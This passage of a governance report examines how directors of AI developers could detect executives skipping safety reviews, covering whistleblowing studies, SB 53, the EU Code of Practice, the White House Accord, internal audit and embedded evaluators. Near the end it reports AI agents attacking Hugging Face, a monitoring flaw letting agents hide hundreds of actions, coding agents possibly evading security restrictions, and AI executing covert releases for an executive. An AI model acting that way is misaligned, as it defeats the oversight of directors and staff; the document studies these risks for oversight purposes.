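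Ellul and Yerramilli's index also includes how close the chief risk officer's pay is to the chief executive's. A bank presumably cannot easily ignore a risk officer who is paid nearly as much as its chief executive. An AI developer could give its head of safety direct access to directors and still choose someone too junior to use it against the chief executive.

### Who exposes fraud

Directors may hear of wrongdoing from someone with no formal duty to report it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed 17% of the detected cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists and industry regulators also each exposed more cases than the SEC.

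This pattern resembles the one at OpenAI, where directors and the public learned of several episodes from employees and reporters. But the study covers only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden or who might have found them. It also doesn't show that auditors are unimportant, since they may deter fraud.

In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. This is another correlation, and healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the rewards are a plausible explanation. Similar rewards would be hard to offer for reporting a skipped AI safety review, because there may be no money to recover.

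The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, required listed companies to set up anonymous channels for complaints about accounting. According to strategy+business, a National Bureau of Economic Research study found that the share of frauds detected through whistleblowing then fell from 21% to 16%. The share could have fallen because the channels discouraged people from reporting, because auditors caught more frauds, or because employees' reports let companies deal with problems before they became public frauds.

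### Whether hotlines work

Executives presumably fear a hotline only if they expect someone to answer it. For *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) made four inquiries about alleged misconduct to nearly 250 companies to test whether their hotlines were answered. Because he made the inquiries himself, he could track reports that never got through, which a study of real complaints would miss.

About a fifth of the companies had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced, according to ProMarket's account of *The Difficulty of Being Good*, an earlier version of Soltes's paper. Most companies responded promptly to reports that got through. But a prompt reply falls short of a proper investigation, and Soltes's inquiries cannot show how a company would handle an accusation against its own chief executive.

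Directors who receive no reports through a hotline cannot tell from that alone whether it works. Soltes's method suggests that a director can easily check by submitting a test report and seeing whether it arrives.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They acknowledge that the data came from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems. Companies with more internal reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits later. A high number of reports may therefore be a good sign, and a director who sees the number fall should not assume that conduct has improved.

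More reports did not necessarily cause the better outcomes. Companies where staff trust their managers may receive more complaints and break fewer laws. The reports cover every kind of workplace complaint, and very few are likely to have involved a chief executive overriding a control.

In an experiment closer to that situation, researchers gave 83 experienced audit committee members an allegation that executives had falsified financial reports, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010). The members judged how credible the allegation was and decided how much to spend on investigating it. They could fail to investigate sufficiently when it was anonymous. strategy+business, apparently describing the same experiment, reports that they allocated an average of about $24,000 when the allegation was anonymous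 and $40,000 otherwise.

This experiment is better evidence of cause than the studies of real companies because the researchers controlled what differed between the allegations, though spending imaginary money is easier than investigating a colleague. Some of the caution is reasonable, because an anonymous report may lack detail and nobody can question the person who wrote it. In 2023 an OpenAI director asked Sutskever for screenshots, which would be difficult to do with an anonymous report. But the members may also have been protecting themselves, because a thorough investigation can uncover a scandal that makes directors lose their seats.

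Directors will nevertheless sometimes act on a hotline tip against the chief executive and chief financial officer, the two people whom the SEC most often names. At the chemical company Chemours, a tip led to the departure of both, according to The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025). The company said its internal review had not led to any material misstatement of its accounts. One case cannot show how often this happens.

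### What carries over to AI releases

An auditor has agreed accounting standards, a position outside the company, and a paper trail of contracts and payments to follow. People judging the risk of an AI model often lack all three. Two biologists who see the same test results may disagree in good faith about whether a model would help someone make a weapon, whereas two auditors who see the same contract should agree on whether a sale took place. Outside evaluators such as METR test AI models, but that is a different job from checking whether executives followed the company's review procedure.

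How much this matters depends on the kind of override.

| Override | Nearest equivalent in accounting | What someone could compare at an AI developer | How well auditing methods fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | A debt that never enters the books | Models in use and completed reviews | Well, if executives do not control both lists |
| Misreporting | A false entry | The executive's statement and the reviewers' own record | Well, if the reviewers write down their decisions |
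| Overruling | A finance chief insisting on a hopeful estimate | Earlier risk judgements and what happened after release | Only partly, because severe harms are rare |
| Rule change | A new accounting policy that raises profits | The old and new rules, and any model that passes only the new ones | Partly, because no common standard exists for judging the new rules |

A director can check for bypass and misreporting without understanding the risk. For example, Toner used documents to settle the factual question of whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved one enhancement or three. This method works best on bypass and misreporting, which are also the overrides directors most need to check for because they are the hardest to defend.

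Reviewing past estimates is much less useful for catastrophic risks. Suppose an executive puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% for each release when it is really 1%. The chance of having had no disaster after 20 releases is 98% at the executive's estimate and 82% at the true risk, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the estimate was right. Predictions about smaller matters, such as whether a safeguard will hold up against users who try to break it, are easier to test, and a committee could check whether executives' errors on them tend to favour early release.

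Late detection is also easier to remedy in accounting. A company can correct its accounts years later, at great cost to shareholders, but an AI developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied. If half of all detected overrides lasted two years, as half of the accounting frauds did, a developer that released a model every three months could release eight before anyone found the first override. An annual audit might still deter an executive who expects to be caught eventually, but to stop a particular release, a director would have to compare the records before the model went out.

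## What laws and public agreements require

California's SB 53 does more than any other law to inform directors of executive overrides. It requires large AI developers to send employees' safety reports to directors every quarter, but this works only if an employee notices the override and reports it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for a board to oversee severe risks but largely lets the company decide what to tell that board. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, describes a more direct reporting line than either, but it has no legal force.

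### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. They must update the framework every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

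Developers must also follow the framework they publish, which turns some of their promises into legal duties. If the framework requires a review before release and an executive skips it, the company has broken state law. But each company writes its own framework, and OpenAI's lets the chief executive overrule the Safety Advisory Group, so doing that openly breaks neither the framework nor the law. The law also gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, the same delay that OpenAI and Microsoft allow themselves.

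SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban isn't expressly limited to public statements, so a prosecutor could argue that it covers a chief executive who falsely tells staff that a model needs no review. However, a court might decide that a remark to a colleague is not a statement by the company.

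The internal reporting channel is the part of the law that matters most for directors. Large developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

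That exception removes the duty to show the accused executive the report, but does not forbid anyone to show it to him. It also depends on what the employee writes. If she reports that "the new model skipped its review" and accuses nobody, the executive who ordered the review skipped may receive her report along with the directors. The law also doesn't require the channel to be independent of management, so a lawyer who works for the chief executive could run it.

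The channel is for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but the engineer who switches on a model for customers might not. (California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees of every kind, might still protect her if she reports a breach of the law.)

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as protecting people who report to regulators or their employers. It would therefore do little for a researcher whose employer objected to what he told an outside evaluator such as METR, which is how Tomek Korbak described his dismissal from OpenAI. Reports to a director are probably covered, since directors have authority over employees, but the clause on reporting does not mention directors.

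The duty to report incidents is even less likely to expose an override. Developers generally have 15 days to tell the state about a loss of control or unauthorised access that causes injury or damage, and 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Skipping a review is not such an incident, and the reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to directors. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought it was a mistake to settle for this narrower law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047.

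In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to improve their cybersecurity. Under those rules the agents might have been caught sooner, but directors would not learn any more about what executives do.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, sets out one way to meet those duties. Its drafters say on artificialintelligenceact.eu that it is voluntary. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other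 ways, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Signatories must divide responsibility for risk among several levels of the company. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the top level as "the management body in its supervisory function or another independent body". At most American companies, that would be the board of directors or one of its committees. Executives come next, followed by operational teams and any internal or external assurance providers, such as auditors.

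The Code also expects someone to give the supervisory body assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate. This could reveal an override if an auditor checked whether each release had been through its review. But an auditor could find the written process adequate without checking whether the chief executive had followed it. The Code sets no deadline for telling directors about a skipped review.

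A company can meet this part of the Code by assigning responsibility for supporting and monitoring risk management to an executive who does not run research or product development. That executive has less to gain from a quick release, though the chief executive may still control their job.

A company also has some choice over which board oversees it. In the EU, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary have this role. They could receive every report the Code calls for and still know little about a decision made in San Francisco.

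Under the Code, signatories should not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks, and should remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. The rule against retaliation protects a worker who tells a regulator about an override, but the regulator doesn't have to tell the directors.

### New York, Illinois and California's auditor laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It does not appear to require anything like SB 53's quarterly reports to directors, so a New York regulator could learn of a problem before the board did.

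| Rules | In force | Who is covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Mainly developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, which the Code helps companies follow | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market, whatever their revenue | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
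| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Mainly developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million under SB 53, or about 26 minutes of revenue, and $600 million under the EU's rules. The company pays either penalty, so neither may do much to deter an executive who expects to gain personally from an early release.

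Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits. These usefully supplement a reporting channel because they don't rely on an employee being brave enough to speak up. How well an audit detects an override depends on what the auditor checks. Suppose a developer makes 12 releases in a year and an executive lets one of them skip its review. An auditor who picks four releases at random has a one in three chance of including that one. If she compares all 12 with the reviewers' records, she will find it, unless the executive left it off the list of releases he gave her.

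An annual audit is also slow. If overrides are equally likely at any time of year, they will be about six months old on average when the audit year ends, and the auditor will still have to write the report.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both from September 2026, create a process for validating auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Directors could trust a validated auditor more than one the company had picked with no outside check. But validation alone does not determine whether the auditor reports to the directors or to the chief executive.

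### An executive tells staff that a model needs no review

Suppose that on 11 January 2027 a chief executive tells staff that the lawyers have cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review. The lawyers have not done so, and the company's published framework requires the review. The company releases the model to customers in California and the EU on 18 January. On 20 January, a safety researcher who doubts the chief executive's claim reports it through the anonymous channel.

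Under SB 53, nobody has to tell the directors anything on 11 January. The company breaks the law when it releases the model without the review. After the researcher reports it, the company must update her monthly on its investigation and share her report with the directors that quarter, so they should hear by 31 March, 72 days after customers got the model. If the company sends its quarterly report early and she files just afterwards, the directors may not hear until the end of June.

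She could also go straight to the attorney general, who can sue the company. SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for that, and the attorney general does not have to inform the directors first.

The Code puts more weight on what companies must report to the regulator. By the time a model goes on the EU market, a signatory must send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model's risks and why they are acceptable. A chief executive who overrode the safety board would have to send a report without the board's review to support it, or send none. If a well-known company launches a model and no report arrives, the AI Office has a reason to ask why, even if no employee has complained.

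The chief executive might answer that the model is a small update to an older one and that the older report still covers it. The directors might learn of the dispute from the Commission's letters, if the company's lawyers passed them on, or later from an internal auditor.

If nobody reports the untrue statement, SB 53's quarterly report to the directors will not mention it. A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new model, so a director could still notice that the summary was missing or did not mention the safety board. An executive who was willing to lie to staff might also publish a misleading summary, but investigators could later check that written statement. For a minor update, the company may not have to publish anything.

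Murati resolved her doubt by asking the general counsel before the release. Neither SB 53 nor the Code would have required her or the general counsel to tell the directors what she found.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Microsoft did not sign. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

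The signatories of the White House AI accord agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls and the internal and external auditors", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee must also make sure the company fixes any problems.

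This is close to what an auditor would recommend, because directors would hear from several groups and could notice if their accounts differed. The internal team is the most useful addition for OpenAI, because the company's agreements with the attorneys general did not require one.

The Accord's controls mostly concern what models do. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats and are meant to stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways. The internal team has to ensure that "all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A required safety review is arguably a control, so a chief executive who skips it has stopped a control from operating. A team that read the text more narrowly could check every monitoring system without asking who approved the release.

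The Accord does not specify how often the committee should receive reports or whether executives may edit them first. It also does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

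A company that ignores the Accord faces no legal penalty. The Accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law as the technology develops. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the Accord's ideas, including independent evaluation and strong corporate governance.

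Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The committee's first meeting could come four months after the signing.

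### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53. When the state sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, its Attorney General cited California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws at the head of the complaint. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was under strict control, an allegation close to what SB 53 prohibits.

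If that argument succeeds, a developer could be liable for misleading the public about its safety procedures even where SB 53 does not apply. An executive who bypassed a review the company had advertised would then expose it to legal risk, giving its lawyers a reason to tell the directors. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

The case also shows how slowly outsiders get information. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, by mid-November OpenAI had handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that Bonta's office said it still did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.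 OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

State laws may also face federal opposition. CBS News reported that Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation.

### Whether the law should design the board

None of these instruments gives a safety committee a legal right to approve releases. Lawmakers have good reasons to be careful about creating one. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors, OpenAI has a nonprofit with its own board, and Google's AI work is part of a much larger company, so a committee designed for one could fit the others badly. Delaware law already leaves directors wide discretion over how they monitor a company's main risks.

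Requiring a committee also does not guarantee that it will get the information it needs. Nearly all the companies in the American fraud cases that Beasley and colleagues studied had an audit committee. If lawmakers required independent safety committees, chief executives might tell them less, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts, and the public might assume that the problem was solved.

Cost is another objection. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "teams, technology, internal policies, committees to review them" all slow development, and that stricter rules could protect established companies from new competitors. He also thought such protections might be necessary. The objection is weaker for a law that covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, since they can afford to report to their directors.

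One argument for prescribing internal oversight is that if companies are free to design their own, the executives it is meant to check will have a large say in the design and can change it later. OpenAI promised its directors a monthly report in 2023 and had dropped the promise from its framework by 2025. No law required it to keep the report or explain the change. Leaving the matter to companies has also produced little internal auditing. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on it, and seven got zero.

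Lawmakers could also require companies to disclose how their boards work without dictating how to set them up. Crowell & Moring notes that an investors' committee has recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission make companies disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. Investors could then compare companies, but an accurate description of a committee might still reveal little about whether it hears bad news.

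The arguments against prescribing a board's structure apply much less to rules about what directors must be told. SB 53 already requires quarterly reports to directors and lets each company decide who sits on the board. Lawmakers could require faster reports when an employee accuses an executive, or require the company to tell directors about any release that went ahead without its required review. Such a duty would add little work and suit almost any board. Someone inside the company would still have to notice the missing review, though, and an executive who had hidden it from staff would also have reason to hide it from the person who writes the report.

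## Designs proposed to keep boards informed

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers should have an internal audit team that answers to the board. The head of internal audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports on how large the risks are. The auditors could also look for a missing safety review without waiting for an employee to report it.

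The auditors would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company was following its own safety framework. Schuett expects staff to be tempted to comply only superficially, because a pause is so costly. The same access would let the auditors compare records to expose misreporting and bypass.

He also suggests employees could take concerns to the auditors, though he concedes this isn't a typical role for them. An engineer whose manager threatened to fire her for speaking up could go to a team outside that manager's control, and sensitive information would stay inside the company.

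Schuett cites Altman's dismissal in 2023 as a warning about badly informed boards, but adds that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. Judging from later testimony and reporting, auditors would probably have helped most with the GPT-4 enhancements, because they could have found the answer in the Deployment Safety Board's existing documents.

One drawback is that auditors can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in its methods. He argues that rushing can cost more than delay, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument will not persuade an executive who expects the launch to go well.

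Schuett accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, even though the auditors are independent on paper. He would add outside auditors and other independent reviewers. He also worries that few people understand both auditing and AI. For detecting overrides, this shortage is a smaller problem than management's influence, because checking whether a review took place requires little knowledge of AI.

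### How an audit could find an override

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices in setting up internal audit. Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and security), or the company's governance. Governance includes release gates, the points where a model needs permission to proceed, and controls on overrides.

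Governance audits cost the least of the three and disrupt work the least. They also stay valid longest, because decision-makers change less often than models do. Their weakness is that good documentation can hide poor practices. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and procedures but had not fixed known security flaws before its 2017 data breach.

Some of the tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest would reveal overrides. An auditor could look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or written dissent. She could compare releases with the company's stated risk limits and ask about every exception. She could also check whether the framework had ever stopped or changed a release. If it had not done so in several years, she would have reason to ask whether the reviews made any difference.

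Another test checks that the model customers use is the one evaluators tested. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a model's files, and the fingerprint changes if the files do. Suppose reviewers approve a model on Monday, engineers train it for another week, and an executive releases the new version under the old approval. The paperwork looks complete, but the released model's fingerprint differs from the approved one's. The change may be harmless, so the auditor would have to ask whether it needed another review.

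The right audit frequency is harder to settle. Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit would cover about three releases, all already public. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and one trigger they suggest is a release without its required safety sign-offs, so someone would have to notice that a sign-off was missing before the review could start.

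Automated checks could close that gap by comparing each release with its approval as it happens. But someone must also check the automated system, particularly if it monitors the executives who control it.

Auditors need enough access to do this, but AI developers have good reasons to protect their models from theft. Gomez and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which general auditors would read policies and governance records, while technical specialists would examine models in a closed environment from which they could not export data. An auditor looking for overrides would mostly need release records, minutes and interviews, so fear of model theft is a weak reason to refuse access.

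The company can employ the auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own staff know the organisation and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible option is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. A developer could also change the arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced audit team to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

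### Three lines of defence and ethics boards

Internal audit is the third line in a model that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts from other industries. The first line is the managers who build products and handle the risks, and the second is specialists who support and challenge those managers. Internal audit is the only line outside management. At OpenAI, research and product managers would form the first line, and the Safety Advisory Group looks most like part of the second.

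The model would make clear who should look for a bypass. The main objection is that it can give a false sense of security, because each line may assume another is checking. The second line may also see only what the first chooses to show it, without realising this. Schuett thinks these are problems to fix rather than reasons to abandon the model.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, although 75% of the 14,518 internal audit professionals surveyed in 2015 said their organisation used it. There is somewhat more evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at German multinationals, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, though those perceptions could be wrong.

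An ethics board could give directors another source of information. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a group that might advise directors, oversee releases or receive employees' concerns. The authors think it would work better with a direct channel to the directors, ideally to a risk committee. It might use that channel to report an override or pass on an employee's warning about a bypass. But other teams might assess risks less carefully if they came to rely on the ethics board, so the authors suggest telling those teams what it does and does not check.

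Such a board can be bypassed too. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the 11 members resigned in 2022. The public learned from the resignations that something was wrong, but the company lost most of the people who might have objected next time.

### What experts thought in 2023

Many specialists supported these structures before most of the events at OpenAI became public. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices. Fifty-one experts replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, though fewer answered the optional questions.

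| Practice | Respondents who agreed | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team that reports directly to the board of directors | 86.3% | 51 |
| Outside audits of governance | 86.5% | 37 |
| At least two people make critical decisions | 84.2% | 38 |
| Risk committee of the board of directors | 81.1% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 |

Support was high, but not unusually so for the survey, in which an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices and 98% wanted risk assessments before release. The researchers suspect that abstract wording made it easier to agree. A person can favour a risk committee and still oppose giving it a veto, and the researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons.

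The sample leaned towards experts the researchers knew, and the answers are more than three years old. They show that internal audit was a mainstream idea in this small field in 2023, but not whether it works or what the same people would say now.

### A launch list, a lock and two kinds of record

A board could catch a bypass earlier by comparing its approvals with a list of planned launches and a supporting record of what the company's servers are running. Each entry on the list would give the model, the date, the customers and the person responsible, and reviewers would send their approvals to the directors separately. No researcher appears to have proposed exactly this for AI boards. The idea follows from the ChatGPT launch, which directors learned about too late to discuss.

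A release lock would go further by preventing software from making a model available to customers until the release board had recorded its approval. The closest published support comes from the survey by Schuett and colleagues, which gave moving a model into live use as an example of a decision for two people to make. One respondent also suggested controls to stop any single person or group from deploying a system that the company's governance bodies had found potentially harmful or illegal.

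That suggestion would not stop a bypass, because nobody has made a finding about a model that skipped review. The lock would have to treat a missing approval as a refusal. An executive could still order an engineer to disable it, but that would involve another person and should leave a trace. If disabling the lock automatically alerted the directors, they would hear about it within minutes.

Executives could also avoid the lock by calling a new model a minor update. An exemption log would address this. Anyone who decides that a model or update needs no review would record the decision, the rule they relied on, their reason and their name, and the directors would receive a copy. Gomez and colleagues propose having auditors test exceptions, but the log itself is an inference from the GPT-4 Turbo dispute. The log could also expose rule changes by showing which models had needed an exemption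 under the old rule.

One objection is that directors would have too much paperwork to read. If staff made 200 entries a year and one was false, a director who read 20 at random would have only a 10% chance of seeing it. She would do better to start with entries about the largest model changes and those written by senior executives.

Murati's experience also suggests that when an executive says lawyers have cleared a model to skip review, the lawyers should have to confirm this in writing to the release board and state the question they answered. This would expose a false claim, whether the executive had lied or misunderstood the advice. No published proposal appears to contain this rule either. Lawyers may object that written advice could lose its legal confidentiality or make them too cautious. They could keep their reasoning private and confirm only whether the rules required a review.

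### People the committee can rely on

Lists and logs help a board only if somebody reads them. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee needs full-time staff. The committee would probably also benefit from its own lawyer. This is an inference from 2023, when directors could hardly question the company's general counsel without alerting Altman. The staff and lawyer could look into any kind of override. They might duplicate management's work, but employing one or two people to compare records would be a small expense for a large AI developer.

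The committee could also meet the company's safety leads regularly, with no executive present. The AICPA's advice that audit committees cultivate key employees as sources supports the general idea. The cases suggest that the meetings should be routine, because if every safety lead sees the committee each month, attending does not mark anyone as a complainer. Sutskever, by contrast, contacted directors privately by disappearing email.

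Private meetings with staff are most useful for uncovering misreporting and overruling, because someone on the staff already knows when these happen. But they also let an employee with a grudge make accusations when the executive isn't there to answer. To guard against this, the committee can ask for documents and hear from the executive before it reaches a conclusion.

A safety lead who expects to lose her job may still say nothing. The committee could therefore require the company to get its consent before dismissing her or cutting her pay. This proposal is an inference from OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in 2026, although a rule limited to safety leads might not have covered them. The rule would make a poor manager harder to remove. The company could still suspend someone's access to sensitive information immediately, then give the committee a few days to examine the evidence.

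### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have less to fear from a chief executive. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to let them work inside OpenAI with "employee-like access", according to NPR. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Evaluators with that access might well learn that a model's review had been skipped, but OpenAI engaged these four to study its models.

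A six-person Apollo team will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

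thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the check most likely to expose an override. Transluce may come closest in early 2027. It and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks, with information on how test results affect release decisions. If a model had gone out despite a bad result, Transluce could ask why.

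OpenAI is offering access to source code, training data, monitoring systems, models still in training and some researchers. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would discourage an engineer who wanted to report a chief executive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

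There are also limits on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an engineer tells Apollo that a model skipped review, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what was missing.

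These terms are still better than those of a pilot that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

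METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered whole companies rather than single models. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved which confidential information METR could publish. A regular review of this kind could cover models that no release board has seen, if the company disclosed them.

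None of the published accounts of the November programme mentions a report to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The evaluators could send the committee every report in full when they send it to management. This proposal is inferred from the concurrent reporting that OpenAI promised in 2023 and is not a term of the agreements. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep details from rivals and hackers, but these are poor reasons to keep them from its own directors.

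Critics also say the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. thezvi welcomes it but considers the access "nothing like employee level". He notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge. The three dismissed researchers call the programme a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

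OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that the industry has no standards for such evaluations. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. But employees can normally read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking permission, so the first phase does not meet Altman's pledge as ordinarily understood.

### When executives can give orders to AI systems

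Most of these designs assume that an executive needs other people's help. To release a model without review, he needs engineers to deploy it, and one of them might object or tell a director. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. Their main concern is that a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. Leaders have always depended on staff who could refuse, but an executive who can give the same orders to AI systems no longer needs those staff.

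The argument also applies, on a smaller scale, to safety reviews. Suppose a chief executive tells an AI agent to release a model in one country, update the launch list and write a reassuring summary for the directors. No engineer receives a strange request, and nobody in Murati's position hears a claim she can check. Private meetings would then help very little, because the safety leads would have nothing to report.

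Davidson and colleagues propose logging how people use powerful AI systems and requiring more than one person to authorise the most consequential uses. For releases, this would mean an agent could not switch on a model until a second person had approved the order, and the committee's staff could read the log. The second person should not report to the first.

The log has to be complete. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood, in their pilot at OpenAI, found a flaw that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions, which might be very broad if the user were a chief executive. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

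Executives may object that such logs would expose personnel matters or secret negotiations. The company could log only orders that affect releases, safety records or monitoring. But somebody must decide which orders those are, and an executive could disguise such an order as routine maintenance.

### The designs tested on three episodes

The table shows whether each design would have alerted directors or stopped the release in three of the episodes at OpenAI, assuming the company had the design at the time and people used it properly.

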